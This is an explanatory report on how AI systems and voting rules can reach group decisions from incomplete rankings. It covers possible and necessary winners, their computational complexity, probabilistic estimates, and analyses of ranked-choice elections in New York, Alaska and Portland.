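# Collective decisions for AI when most people's preferences are incomplete

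## Partial ballots, voting rules and a small example

An AI system that makes a decision for a group has to combine differing preferences, and it usually has only partial information about them. One person may have named a favourite, another may have compared two options, and a third may not have answered. Voting theory is the study of rules that turn individual preferences into a group decision, and most of these rules need a complete ranking from every voter. When rankings are incomplete, it may be unclear whether the answers so far determine the group's choice, and whether the system should ask for more preferences or choose now.

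The group can be small or very large. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one language-model agent that serves several users at once. Each user has a private context and a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is for that person), and a single action by the agent affects them all. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, compared the answers with its written specification for the models, and adopted changes based on the disagreements. Training language models involves even less information per person. An annotator picks the better of two responses, and the dataset typically doesn't record who chose, which leaves about one bit per voter, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*.

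Online consultations collect more answers from each person, but those answers don't cover a much larger share of the options. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) released the votes from a consultation on the future of Europe in which 54,421 people voted on 4,366 proposals. Participants cast 892,273 votes, or about 16 each, so the average participant judged less than 0.4% of the proposals.

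Boutilier and Rosenschein (2016), in *Incomplete Information and Communication in Voting*, give two practical reasons not to ask everyone for a full ranking. There may be too many options to list (all feasible schedules for a group trip, for example), and ranking them may take more effort than the decision warrants. They add that part of a ranking can be enough to reach the correct decision. Even short lists take noticeable effort to rank. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, cite experiments by Cunow and colleagues in which increasing the number of candidates from three to six led voters to spend less effort learning the candidates' positions and to fall back on arbitrary shortcuts.

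### Ballots and completions

Let n be the number of voters and m the number of options. A ranking lists all m options from best to worst without ties, and a profile is the collection of all voters' rankings. There are m! possible rankings (m × (m−1) × … × 1), so there are 6 for three options and about 40 million for eleven.

A partial ballot records the known comparisons in one voter's ranking and leaves some pairs of options unordered. If a voter ranks a over b and b over c, we can infer without asking that they rank a over c. A top-k ballot is a partial ballot that ranks only the voter's k favourite options, so a top-1 ballot names a single favourite. A partial profile is one in which some voters' rankings are incomplete.

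A completion of a partial profile is a full profile that agrees with everything in the partial one. Lang (2020) illustrates this with three voters and three options in the survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*. One voter says only that a is the favourite, which leaves two possible rankings. Another says only that b is better than a, which leaves three, because c can go above both, between them or below both. The last voter gives the full ranking c, a, b. The partial profile therefore has 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 completions. Because the numbers multiply from voter to voter, listing every completion soon becomes impractical. If ten voters each name only a favourite among five options, there are about 63 trillion completions.

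### Voting rules

Positional scoring rules award points by position in each ranking and elect the option with the highest total. Plurality is the rule that gives one point for each first place and none for any other position. With m options, the Borda count gives m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second place and so on down to 0 for last. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next remaining option on each ballot, until one option has a majority.

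Other rules compare options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Some profiles have none, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each head-to-head vote it wins and usually half a point for a tie, then elects the option with the most points. Maximin counts how many voters rank an option above each of its rivals and takes the lowest of these counts as the option's score. It elects the option with the highest score. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

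Voting rules can produce different winners even when every ranking is complete. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates: three rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A.

| Rule | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 8 first places, against 7 for B and 6 for C |
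| Borda | B | 44 points, against 38 for C |
| IRV | B | beats A by 13 to 8 once D and C are out |
| Copeland | C | wins all three of its contests |
| Maximin | C | 11 votes in its worst contest, against 10 for B |

A wins under plurality although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. Whether a set of ballots is "enough" therefore depends on the voting rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) points out that, for AI systems that make recommendations to groups, the choice of how to combine preferences can change the final action even when users express them in full. The rules also differ in which gaps matter, since a missing second choice has no effect under plurality but can change the result under all the others.

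*Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) lists three ways to run such a rule on partial ballots. One can apply the rule to every possible completion of the ballots and collect the results, fill the gaps by some procedure and then apply the rule, or rewrite the rule so that it accepts partial ballots directly.

Filling in partial ballots always requires an assumption. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) completes ballots that name one candidate by copying the proportions found among voters who had the same first choice but ranked more candidates. Suppose 100 voters list only A, while 50 others rank A first and continue, 30 with B second and 20 with C second. The procedure then turns 60 of the 100 short ballots into A, B, C and 40 into A, C, B. That is reasonable if people who stop early have similar preferences to those who continue,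 but this cannot be checked from the ballots alone.

Changing the voting rule to handle partial ballots leaves just as much to decide. The Borda count has no single form for such ballots, and *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) compares three ways to score the candidates a voter leaves out. With five candidates, its scale runs from 5 points for first place to 1 for last. If a ballot ranks only three, the "untreated" count gives the ranked candidates 5, 4 and 3 points and the other two nothing. The "modified" count gives the ranked candidates 3, 2 and 1, so a shorter ballot carries less weight. The "averaged" count gives them 5, 4 and 3 and splits the remaining 3 points equally, so the two unranked candidates get 1.5 each. Fox and Bruyns favour averaging because every ballot is then worth the same total number of points. The untreated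 count rewards voters for ranking only their favourite, who gets full points while every rival gets zero.

*Ranking with Confidence* (2026) objects more generally to the common practice of treating unranked candidates as tied for last, arguing that this interprets neutrality or lack of knowledge as disapproval. The strength of the objection depends on why the candidates are unranked. A voter who picks three favourites from a list of five has placed the other two below them, whereas a voter who knows only three of the five has expressed no view on where the others belong.

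### How information goes missing

Sometimes, part-way through a poll, some voters have submitted complete rankings and others have submitted nothing, so each absent voter could still hold any of the m! rankings. Lang's example is a date-finding poll, where answers arrive one by one and everyone who has answered would like to know as early as possible which dates they no longer need to keep free.

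Far more often, in elections at least, voters take part but rank only some of the candidates. New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary had eleven candidates on the ballot and allowed at most five ranks. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* (Hutchinson and Mohamud, 2025), a study for the advocacy group FairVote, uses the city's ballot records and reports that 78% of voters ranked at least two candidates, 48% used all five ranks, and voters ranked 3.5 candidates on average. Even a ballot with five names leaves six candidates unordered, with 720 possible orders. A ballot with one name leaves ten, with over 3.6 million. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* reports that real ranked elections contain many partial ballots, apart from a handful of elections in the Australian state of Victoria.

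Voters can also provide scattered comparisons, where each voter has judged only some of the options and the others could be anywhere in that voter's ranking. This happens when people rank the films they have seen, or when a consultation website shows each visitor a handful of proposals. It also happens to all voters at once when a new option is added after they have voted. These gaps tend to be much larger than those left by early stopping. If each supported proposal counts as better than each opposed one, a participant in the European consultation who cast eight votes in favour and eight against would provide 64 comparisons, out of roughly 9.5 million pairs of proposals. Lang warns that with such ballots, almost every option can typically still win.

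Konczak and Lang distinguish two reasons for a gap in a ballot. The voter may have a complete ranking of which only part is known, or may refuse to compare some options. Completions suit the first case, because one of them is then the true profile, but a voter who refuses to compare options may have no true ranking to find.

We can rarely tell from a ballot alone which kind of voter cast it. In a post-election survey that Hutchinson and Mohamud cite, 87% of the New Yorkers who had ranked only one candidate said it was the only one they liked. Presumably only some of them would have had a view if forced to choose between two of the others. Most of the theory assumes that every voter has a full ranking, even if the ballot shows only part of it. The report returns to voters with real gaps in their rankings when it discusses predicting missing votes.

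### Ten voters and three options

Readers can check the different methods by hand on a small partial profile. Ten voters choose among options a, b and c. Three give complete rankings and seven name only a first choice.

| Voters | Ballot | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, then b, then c | nothing |
| 1 | b, then a, then c | nothing |
| 3 | a first | order of b and c |
| 3 | b first | order of a and c |
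| 1 | c first | order of a and b |

All ten first choices are known (5 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c), but seven ballots leave the other two options unranked. Each of these ballots can be completed in two ways, so the partial profile has 2⁷ = 128 completions. Only 32 of them are distinct under the rules above, which depend on how many voters hold each ranking and not on who they are. There are four ways to divide the three incomplete ballots for a between the two possible rankings, four ways for the three incomplete ballots for b, and two for the single ballot for c.

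### Four meanings of "settled"

Researchers use different standards for whether partial ballots like these settle the group's choice. The strictest requires a necessary winner, an option that wins however the missing preferences are filled in. A possible winner wins in at least one such completion. Checking for a necessary winner requires only the ballots and a voting rule, and if there is one, no further answers from voters can change that result.

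An outcome may instead be probable, meaning that the option wins in a large share of the completions, or with high probability under some assumption about how voters would fill the gaps. Xia and Conitzer (2014) explain in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* that if every completion has some chance of being the true profile, an option is a necessary winner exactly when its probability of winning is 1. Below 1, the probability depends on how likely each completion is assumed to be. For instance, counting all 128 completions of the ten-voter profile equally treats each unknown pair as a coin toss.

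A choice can also be nearly optimal without being the winner. Maximum regret measures how much the group could lose by choosing now. It is the largest score gap between the true winner and the chosen option across all completions of the ballots. If maximum regret is small, the chosen option scores close to the winner however the ballots are completed. But the gap is measured in points under a particular scoring rule, and voters may care a lot about a small gap in Borda points.

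Finally, a statistical model can predict the outcome by estimating each person's missing votes from the votes that they and others cast. The group's choice then follows from the completed table. The online consultation platform Polis, for example, where participants vote on one another's statements, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement before it sorts participants into opinion groups. Lequeu and colleagues compared several prediction methods on fourteen datasets and found little or no correlation between a method's accuracy on individual votes and how well it preserved the overall pattern of support. A predicted outcome can therefore misstate what the group wants even when most guesses about individual votes are correct.

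## Testing whether the outcome is already settled

Konczak and Lang introduced the terms for the strictest standard. A necessary winner finishes alone in first place in every completion, and a possible winner does so in at least one. A necessary co-winner finishes first or ties for first in every completion. A profile can have several possible winners. It can have at most one necessary winner and often has none.

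### The ten voters under different rules

All ten voters have named their first choice, but seven have not ranked the other two options. Borda gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third, so each of these seven ballots has only one point left to assign, to whichever of the two unranked options comes second.

| Option | Points already certain | Points still open to it | Range |
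|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 4 | 11 to 15 |
| b | 10 | 4 | 10 to 14 |
| c | 2 | 6 | 2 to 8 |

Option c cannot win, because its best score is below the worst score of a. Option a wins if it gets every open point available to it. But b wins by 14 to 11 if the a voters and the c voter all put b second and the b voters all put c second. So the possible winners are a and b, and there is no necessary winner.

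The same ballots come much closer to settling the outcome under the other rules. Under plurality, a is a necessary winner, since only first places count. Under IRV, Copeland's rule and maximin, the result depends only on whether the voter who chose c prefers a or b, which the ballot doesn't show. Option a wins if that voter prefers a and ties with b at five votes each otherwise, so it is a necessary co-winner under all three rules.

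### A test for necessary winners

Xia and Conitzer give a test for positional scoring rules that does not require listing the completions. Option x is not a necessary winner if some rival w can score at least as many points as x in some completion, so we can check each rival in turn by finding the completion that favours it most.

Finding that completion is easy because a total score is a sum over ballots, and completing one ballot in a particular way does not restrict the others. As Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, explain, it is enough to find the largest possible difference between w's points and x's points on each ballot separately and then add these differences up. Here is the calculation for a, with b as the rival:

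| Ballots | Completion that favours b most | b's points minus a's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with a, b, c | already complete | −2 |
| 1 with b, a, c | already complete | +1 |
| 3 with a first | a, b, c | −3 |
| 3 with b first | b, c, a | +6 |
| 1 with c first | c, b, a | +1 |
| Total | | +3 |

The total is positive, so b can beat a and a is not a necessary winner. Running the test the other way round shows that a can beat b by up to 5 points. (These two gaps are also the starting point for choosing by regret.)

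How to complete a ballot depends on whether the voter has already ranked x above w. If not, we put w as high and x as low as the known comparisons allow, and we can do both on the same ballot. If the voter has ranked x above w, the two moves can conflict, because lowering x also lowers w. To help w the most, we keep between them only the options that the voter has placed below x and above w. These options form a block, with x at the top and w at the bottom. Of the positions in the ranking that the other comparisons allow for the block, we choose the one where the gap in points between x and w is smallest.

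Under Borda the gap is the same wherever the block sits, but under other scoring rules it can depend heavily on the block's position. Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, mention the Formula 1 points scale, which since 2010 has run 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1. If w comes directly after x, it is 7 points behind in second place but only 1 point behind in tenth.

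Comparing each option's lowest possible total with the others' highest can miss a necessary winner. For example, three voters use Borda to choose among four options. One ranks them a, b, c, d, another ranks them b, a, d, c, and the third has told us only that a is better than b. On the third ballot, a can get from 1 to 3 points and b from 0 to 2, so a's total is between 6 and 8 and b's is between 5 and 7. These ranges overlap, but a wins however the third ballot is completed, because a and b tie on the first two ballots, a beats b on the third, and neither c nor d can total more than 4.

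| Option | From the two complete ballots | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 6 to 8 |
| b | 5 | 5 to 7 |
| c | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| d | 1 | 1 to 4 |

Option a is a necessary winner, even though the ranges for a and b overlap. Whatever the third voter's full ranking is, a finishes at least one point ahead of b, and c and d cannot catch up. Comparing only the ranges would leave open a 7 to 6 win for b, but those two scores require different rankings from the third voter. Option b gets 7 only if that voter ranks a first and b second, which gives a 8. Option a gets 6 only if that voter ranks a third and b last, which gives b 5. The ballot-by-ballot test finds that a must win because it never combines scores from two different rankings by the same voter.

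The number of steps grows slowly with the size of the election. Testing one option involves m−1 rivals, n ballots and at most m places for each block, so 100 options and 10,000 voters require fewer than 100 million small steps once we have worked out which options each voter ranks above which others. Xia and Conitzer extend the approach to maximin by checking pairs of rivals. The approach doesn't carry over to Copeland's rule, where points depend on majorities across all the ballots, so the best way to complete one ballot depends on how we complete the others.

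### Why possible winners are harder to find

An option is not a necessary winner if a rival beats it in at least one completion, but it is a possible winner only if there is a completion in which no rival beats it. Suppose seven voters hold a plurality election. Two put c first, and the other five put c last without ordering a and b. Option c can beat a if all five prefer b, and it can beat b if all five prefer a. It cannot beat both in the same completion, because one of them must get at least three of the five votes.

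This is still easy to test for plurality. Betzler and Dorn give x first place on every ballot that allows it, then check whether the remaining first places can go to rivals without any of them overtaking x. This is a network-flow problem, like routing goods through pipes of limited capacity, and fast algorithms for it have existed for decades. Under Borda, a candidate's points depend on its position on each ballot, so lowering one rival raises others.

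Xia and Conitzer used this effect to show how hard the Borda case can be. They started from exact cover by 3-sets, a problem known to be hard. It gives a list of items and a collection of triples of those items, and the task is to pick triples that together contain every item exactly once. They turned this problem into an election whose options are the items, the option x that we want to elect, a strong rival w and a filler option d. Each triple becomes one ballot, which ranks the three items and then d in consecutive places but leaves open where w stands relative to these four.

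For x to win, w must lose points by dropping lower on these ballots. When w drops below all four options, each of the three items moves up a place and gains a point. The profile also contains complete ballots that set the scores so that x still beats an item that has moved up once, but not one that has moved up twice. So w can drop only on ballots whose triples don't overlap, and it loses enough points only if those triples cover every item. Option x is therefore a possible winner exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

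This makes the problem NP-complete. A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means in at most some fixed power of the input size in steps. Here a solution is a completion in which x wins, and we check it by adding up points. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give us one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Similarly, coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those where we can check a counterexample in polynomial time, such as a completion in which x fails to win.

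The Borda problem stays NP-complete even when each ballot leaves at most four pairs of options unordered. In the construction above, a ballot has only five completions, one for each place that w can take, so the difficulty comes from combining ballots.

### From a mistaken claim to a full classification

Konczak and Lang claimed in 2005 that possible and necessary winners could be found in polynomial time under every positional scoring rule, and Walsh's *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation* (2007) repeated the claim. Xia and Conitzer then found a subtle mistake in the proofs. Konczak and Lang's method already handled ballots that do not rank x above w, and Xia and Conitzer added the sliding block for those that do. In work first presented in 2008, they proved that the necessary-winner problem is polynomial for all scoring rules, but that the possible-winner problem is NP-complete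 for Borda and a class of similar rules.

Betzler and Dorn extended the hardness result to almost every "pure" scoring rule. A scoring rule is pure if its points for m options are its points for m−1 options with one more value inserted, as is true of all the common rules. They found polynomial-time algorithms for plurality and for veto, which gives one point for every position except the last. But the problem is NP-complete even for 2-approval, which gives one point to each voter's top two options. Their classification left one rule open, which gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for everything in between. Baumeister and Rothe (2011) proved in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner* that the problem is NP-complete for that rule too.

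The table combines these results with Xia and Conitzer's results for other rules. The results apply when all votes count equally and the number of options can grow. Under the knockout cup rule, options meet in a fixed series of head-to-head majority votes. Under plurality with runoff, the two options with the most first-place votes go to a final head-to-head vote.

| Rule | Is x a necessary winner? | Is x a possible winner? |
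|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | polynomial | polynomial |
| Borda, 2-approval and all other pure scoring rules | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Maximin | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Copeland | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| IRV | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Knockout cup | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff, x must win alone | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff, x may tie | coNP-complete | polynomial |

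The last two rows show that whether a test is easy can depend on how ties are treated. They also fit Xia and Conitzer's general proof that x is a necessary winner exactly when no rival can win or tie in any completion. So if we can quickly test whether an option can win or tie, we can run that test on every rival to find out whether x is certain to win alone.

The middle column matters most for a system that only has to determine whether it can stop asking. The system can check for a necessary winner after every answer under Borda, any other scoring rule or maximin, but no known method of checking is fast on every large profile under IRV or Copeland's rule.

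### What makes the tests easier

All the hard cases in the table need many options. If the number of options is fixed and all votes count equally, both problems are polynomial for any rule whose winner we can compute in polynomial time, because we only need to know how many voters hold each ranking, not which ones. With three options and 100 voters, there are 6¹⁰⁰ complete profiles, a number with 78 digits, but only about 97 million different sets of counts. A polynomial algorithm can still be slow. Five options have 120 rankings, so the number of sets of counts grows roughly as the 119th power of the number of voters. *Query Evaluation in Election Databases* (Kimelfeld, Kolaitis and Tibi, 2019) improves on this for scoring rules with an algorithm in which the power of the number of voters stays the same however many options there are.

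Unequal votes, such as those of shareholders, remove this advantage. Walsh reports that with weighted votes the possible-winner problem is NP-complete for Borda, veto, IRV and plurality with runoff when there are three or more options, and for Copeland and maximin when there are four or more.

With top-k ballots, the necessary-winner test for scoring rules no longer needs a block. In the worst case for x, an unranked rival goes directly below the ranked options and an unranked x goes last. In an election with eleven candidates, like New York's 2025 primary, a ballot that ranks neither x nor the rival could put the rival up to 5 Borda points ahead if it ranks five other candidates, and up to 9 points ahead if it ranks only one.

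Possible winners also become easier to find under some rules. Top-k ballots belong to a wider family in which each voter ranks tiers of options but leaves the options within a tier unordered. Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020), in *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, report that with such ballots the problem can be solved in polynomial time for 2-approval and every other rule that awards only two different numbers of points. The problem remains hard for Borda. Baumeister and Rothe cite two independent proofs that it is NP-complete even when two ballots are blank and all the others are complete.

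Chakraborty and Kolaitis studied voters who rank only the options they know, so the other options could go anywhere in their rankings. Even with this restriction, the problem remains NP-complete for every pure scoring rule except plurality and veto. Their proof uses ballots that each omit at most two options.

The result changes if everyone omits the same options. Baumeister and Rothe describe a committee in which some members vote on a meeting date and go on holiday before more dates become available. If all the members have voted by then, every ballot ranks all the old dates and none of the new ones. Xia and Conitzer report that the possible-winner problem can then be solved in polynomial time under Borda, but is still NP-complete under Copeland and maximin. An AI system that adds a late proposal to a finished Borda vote therefore faces an easier problem than one whose users have each judged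 a different handful of proposals.

It can also help to know that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line, as prices do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median favourite is then the Condorcet winner. Walsh therefore calculates the median twice, first using the lowest favourite each voter could have and then using the highest. If both medians are the same option, that option is certain to be the Condorcet winner.

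Suppose five people are choosing a room temperature in whole degrees. Two have said that 20 is their favourite. The other three have given only ranges: 18 to 19, 20 to 22 and 21 to 23. The median of all five people's lowest possible favourites is 20, and so is the median of their highest. Any rule that elects the Condorcet winner will therefore choose 20 degrees, although three favourites are still unknown.

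Imber and colleagues study a related case in which candidates have known positions on one or more issues, each voter's position is known only to within a range, and voters rank candidates by distance. With eleven candidates and one issue, a voter can have at most 56 different rankings, compared with about 40 million without this structure, because the order of two candidates changes only at the midpoint between them. Testing for a necessary winner still takes polynomial time for every scoring rule and any fixed number of issues. Finding possible winners under 2-approval becomes polynomial when there is one issue. Results of this kind are certain only as long as the assumption about voters holds, and one person who prefers both 18 and 23 degrees to 20 would violate it.

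### Whole rankings or single comparisons

How a system asks its questions can affect how easily it can tell when to stop. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (Walsh, 2008) compares two ways of collecting preferences. The system can ask each voter in turn for a full ranking, so that at any moment some ballots are complete and the others blank, or it can ask any voter for individual comparisons in any order. In both cases, the system can stop once only one option can still win.

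For a knockout cup with weighted votes and at least four options, checking whether the outcome is already settled takes polynomial time if the system collects whole rankings, but is coNP-complete if it collects single comparisons. In Walsh's proof of coNP-completeness, A meets B, the winner meets C, and the winner of that match meets D. The incomplete ballots have different weights, and each ranks A above C but leaves everything else open. The complete ballots ensure that D wins the cup unless C reaches the final and beats D.

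C can reach the final only if B beats A and then loses to C. This requires at least half the weight of the incomplete ballots to rank B above A, and at least half to rank C above B. No single ballot can do both, because a voter who ranks B above A, and A above C, also ranks B above C. So the incomplete ballots must divide into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is another NP-complete problem. This difficulty disappears with blank ballots, because they contain no fixed comparisons.

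Walsh concludes that it may be better to collect whole rankings. This argument is about computing time, which has to be weighed against the effort of voters, who may find ranking many options much harder than making a few comparisons. The argument also applies only to some rules. Under Borda, the check takes polynomial time whether voters give whole rankings or single comparisons. Walsh lists Copeland's rule as easy in both cases, but Xia and Conitzer's later proof contradicts this for single comparisons.

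Sometimes a system can act before there is a necessary winner, because it needs only a fact about the winner. Kimelfeld and colleagues describe an election in which no single candidate is certain to win, but at least one winner is a Republican in every completion. In the ten-voter profile under Borda, if a and b are both restaurants in the city centre and c is not, the group could already arrange transport to the centre. But checking such facts is harder than checking for a necessary winner. To refute the claim about Republicans, we need a completion in which no Republican wins, which again means preventing several candidates from winning at once. Kimelfeld and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete for all pure scoring rules except plurality and veto.

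### Running times in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual profiles are much easier. Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners*, built and timed programs for both problems under plurality, 2-approval and Borda. To find necessary winners, they sped up Xia and Conitzer's test. Their program tests only the options with the highest best-case score, since any other option loses in the completion where one of these gets its maximum. It also tries the strongest rivals first and stops at the first one that can beat the option being tested. With 100 options and 10,000 voters, the program took 10 seconds or less on a large server. In most cases it was 10 to 20 times faster than a simpler version.

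For possible winners under 2-approval and Borda, their program runs quick checks before slower ones. The option with the highest best-case score must be a possible winner, because nothing can beat it when it gets that score. An option whose best-case score is below the average cannot win, because the winner always has at least the average. In the ten-voter profile, a has the highest best-case score, 15, so it is a possible winner. The average is 10, so c, whose best score is 8, is not. If an option remains undecided, as b does, the program tries to complete the ballots so that it wins. It gives the option its best score on each ballot and arranges the others to keep the current leaders' scores low. If this fails, the option may still be a possible winner.

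The program uses an exact method only after that. It writes the question as an integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a commercial solver. Each variable is 1 if a particular voter puts a particular option in a particular position, and 0 otherwise. With m options and n voters there are m²n variables, or 6.25 million for 25 options and 10,000 voters.

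Most simulated elections did not need the solver. In tests with 25 options and between 10 and 10,000 voters, the program used it for 13 of 75 elections under 2-approval and 9 of 75 under Borda. All 13 2-approval cases finished within 148 seconds. Six of the nine Borda cases hit the time limit of 2,000 seconds, while the Borda elections that did not need the solver took less than 53 seconds each. In another 10,000 simulated Borda elections, with 10 options and 100 voters, the quick checks were enough in about 92% of cases.

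Chakraborty and colleagues also used two real datasets: ratings of up to 24 kinds of travel attraction by 5,456 people, and comparisons of eight desserts by 228 people. The quick checks found all the possible winners in under 23 seconds, and under every rule more than one option could still win. These running times are encouraging for a group choosing among a couple of dozen options, but they are weak evidence about large online consultations. For the consultation on the future of Europe, which had 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals, the same integer program would have about a trillion variables.

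## How often missing rankings could change a real result

An option counts as a possible winner whether it wins in one completion out of a million or in all but one. Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010) distinguish these cases in *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination* by calculating the share of completions in which each option wins. If some completions are more likely than others, each can be weighted by its probability. The weighted share is the option's probability of winning, which is only as reliable as the assumption about how voters would have completed their rankings.

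### The ten voters by coin toss

Under Borda, either a or b could win the ten-voter election, depending on the missing rankings in the seven incomplete ballots. Option a has 11 certain points, b has 10, and c cannot catch up. Suppose that each incomplete ballot is equally likely to rank either of the two remaining options second.

Six of the tosses set the second choices of voters who put a or b first. A toss favors a if it makes a voter for b put a second, or if it makes a voter for a put c second, since b then misses a point. If H of these six tosses favor a, then a leads b by H − 3 points when the c voter puts b second, and by H − 1 points when the c voter puts a second.

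| Tosses that go a's way (H) | Ways this can happen | a's lead if the c voter puts b second | a's lead if the c voter puts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Option a leads in 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 completions in the third column and 57 in the fourth, so it wins alone in 79 of the 128 completions (62%). Options a and b tie in 26 (20%), and b wins alone in 23 (18%).

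Both complete ballots that start with a put b second, and the only complete ballot that starts with b puts a second. If the six incomplete ballots for a and b follow the same pattern, a either wins 15 to 13 or ties at 14, depending on the c voter, so b can no longer win alone. Three ballots are very little evidence for a pattern, but studies of real elections fill in missing rankings in much the same way.

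### Exact counts and estimates

The table groups completions that give the same scores instead of listing all 128. *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2012) turns this idea into a general method. It assumes that voters are independent and that each voter has a list of possible rankings, with a probability for each ranking (estimated from past votes, for example). The program adds one voter at a time and stores only the possible score totals so far and the probability of each. After the last voter, it adds up the probabilities of all the totals that make a given option the winner.

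This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of candidates, but the list of totals can become very long. In tests under plurality, with two possible favourites per voter and 8 gigabytes of memory, the program could handle 1,100 voters with four candidates but only 100 with seven.

When the number of options can grow, exact counting is hard even for rules under which possible winners are easy to find. Bachrach and colleagues prove this for plurality and veto, even if each ballot leaves only one pair of options unordered. Their proof for plurality uses the problem of counting the ways to give each person a different job, when there are as many jobs as people and each person can do only some of them. The people, the jobs and an extra option x become the options in an election. For every job a person can do, one ballot puts that person and that job in the top two places, in unknown order.

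Complete ballots set the other scores so that x wins only if every job takes exactly one of these first places and every person gives up exactly one. Each completion in which x wins therefore matches one way of assigning the jobs. We can quickly find one such assignment, if any exists, but counting them all is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Counting is easier if every ballot is either complete or blank. Bachrach and colleagues give polynomial algorithms for that case under plurality, veto and a few other rules.

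A good estimate takes much less computation. Bachrach and colleagues complete all the ballots at random, find the winner, and repeat this many times. (Each repetition includes every voter; a later section covers random samples of voters.) To get within ε of the true share of completions in which an option wins, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) repetitions. An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 repetitions, regardless of the number of voters. The method works for any rule whose winner we can compute in polynomial time, including IRV and Copeland's rule, for which no fast test for necessary winners is known.

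However, an option that wins in one completion out of a million will almost certainly never win in such a sample, so sampling can show that an outcome is very probable but not that it is certain. Lang reports that Kenig and Kimelfeld later studied estimates whose error is small relative to the true share, and distributions more realistic than treating all completions as equally likely.

### Ranked elections in New York and Alaska

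Real ballots show how much the choice of completion can matter. *Simpler Than You Think* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2026) analysed 54 contests from New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries and 52 from Alaska's 2024 elections, all held under IRV. Under IRV, a ballot is exhausted once every candidate it ranks has been eliminated.

Finding possible winners is NP-complete under IRV, so the study first removes candidates who could not affect the result even if a set number of ballots were added. For each remaining candidate, it finds the fewest extra ballots that would make that candidate win. If at least that many real ballots had run out of ranked candidates early enough, the candidate could have won if the missing rankings were filled in a certain way. The largest calculation, with ten candidates left, took about two days.

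In half of the New York contests (27 of 54), the runner-up could have won if voters had completed their exhausted ballots in a particular way. In four of those, the third-placed candidate could have won too. In Alaska, the runner-up could have won in 4 of the 52 contests.

Deshpande and colleagues then used six completion models to estimate how likely a different winner was. Two models ignore the voter's first choice. One splits the exhausted ballots between the leading candidates in the same proportion as all the other ballots, and the other splits them almost evenly, with a slight lean towards the winner. Three models use the preferences of voters who had the same first choice but ranked more candidates. One of these leaves ballots with five names as they are, because New York allowed no more than five. The sixth model averages the nearly even split with the evidence from voters with the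 same first choice.

Under these models, a different winner was likely in only three contests: the New York mayoral primary, the primary for Queens borough president and Alaska's House District 28. The study also covers four elections in Portland, Oregon, where each district chose three council members. A different result was unlikely in all four, but the estimates sometimes varied by model. In Portland's District 4, the fourth-placed candidate had an 18% chance of winning a seat under the nearly even split, but at most about 3% under the other models.

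### Margins and voters who stop early

The runner-up can win the final round only if the exhausted ballots favour that candidate by more than the winner's margin. If the margin is g votes and there are e exhausted ballots, the runner-up's share of them must be greater than 1/2 + g/(2e).

In New York's Council District 1, Christopher Marte beat Jenny Low by 3,731 votes, and 3,995 ballots ranked neither of them. Low would have won only if about 97% of those voters had preferred her, and the chance of that was close to zero in all the models. In the mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes, and 140,202 ballots ranked neither, so Garcia would have needed only 52.6% of those voters to win.

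If each of those ballots were an independent coin toss, it would be practically impossible for Garcia to get even 52.6% of them. With so many ballots, the split would almost certainly be within half a percentage point of even, and Adams would have won in nearly every completion. Garcia was still the likely winner in the models that use first choices, because the exhausted ballots came disproportionately from groups that preferred her to Adams.

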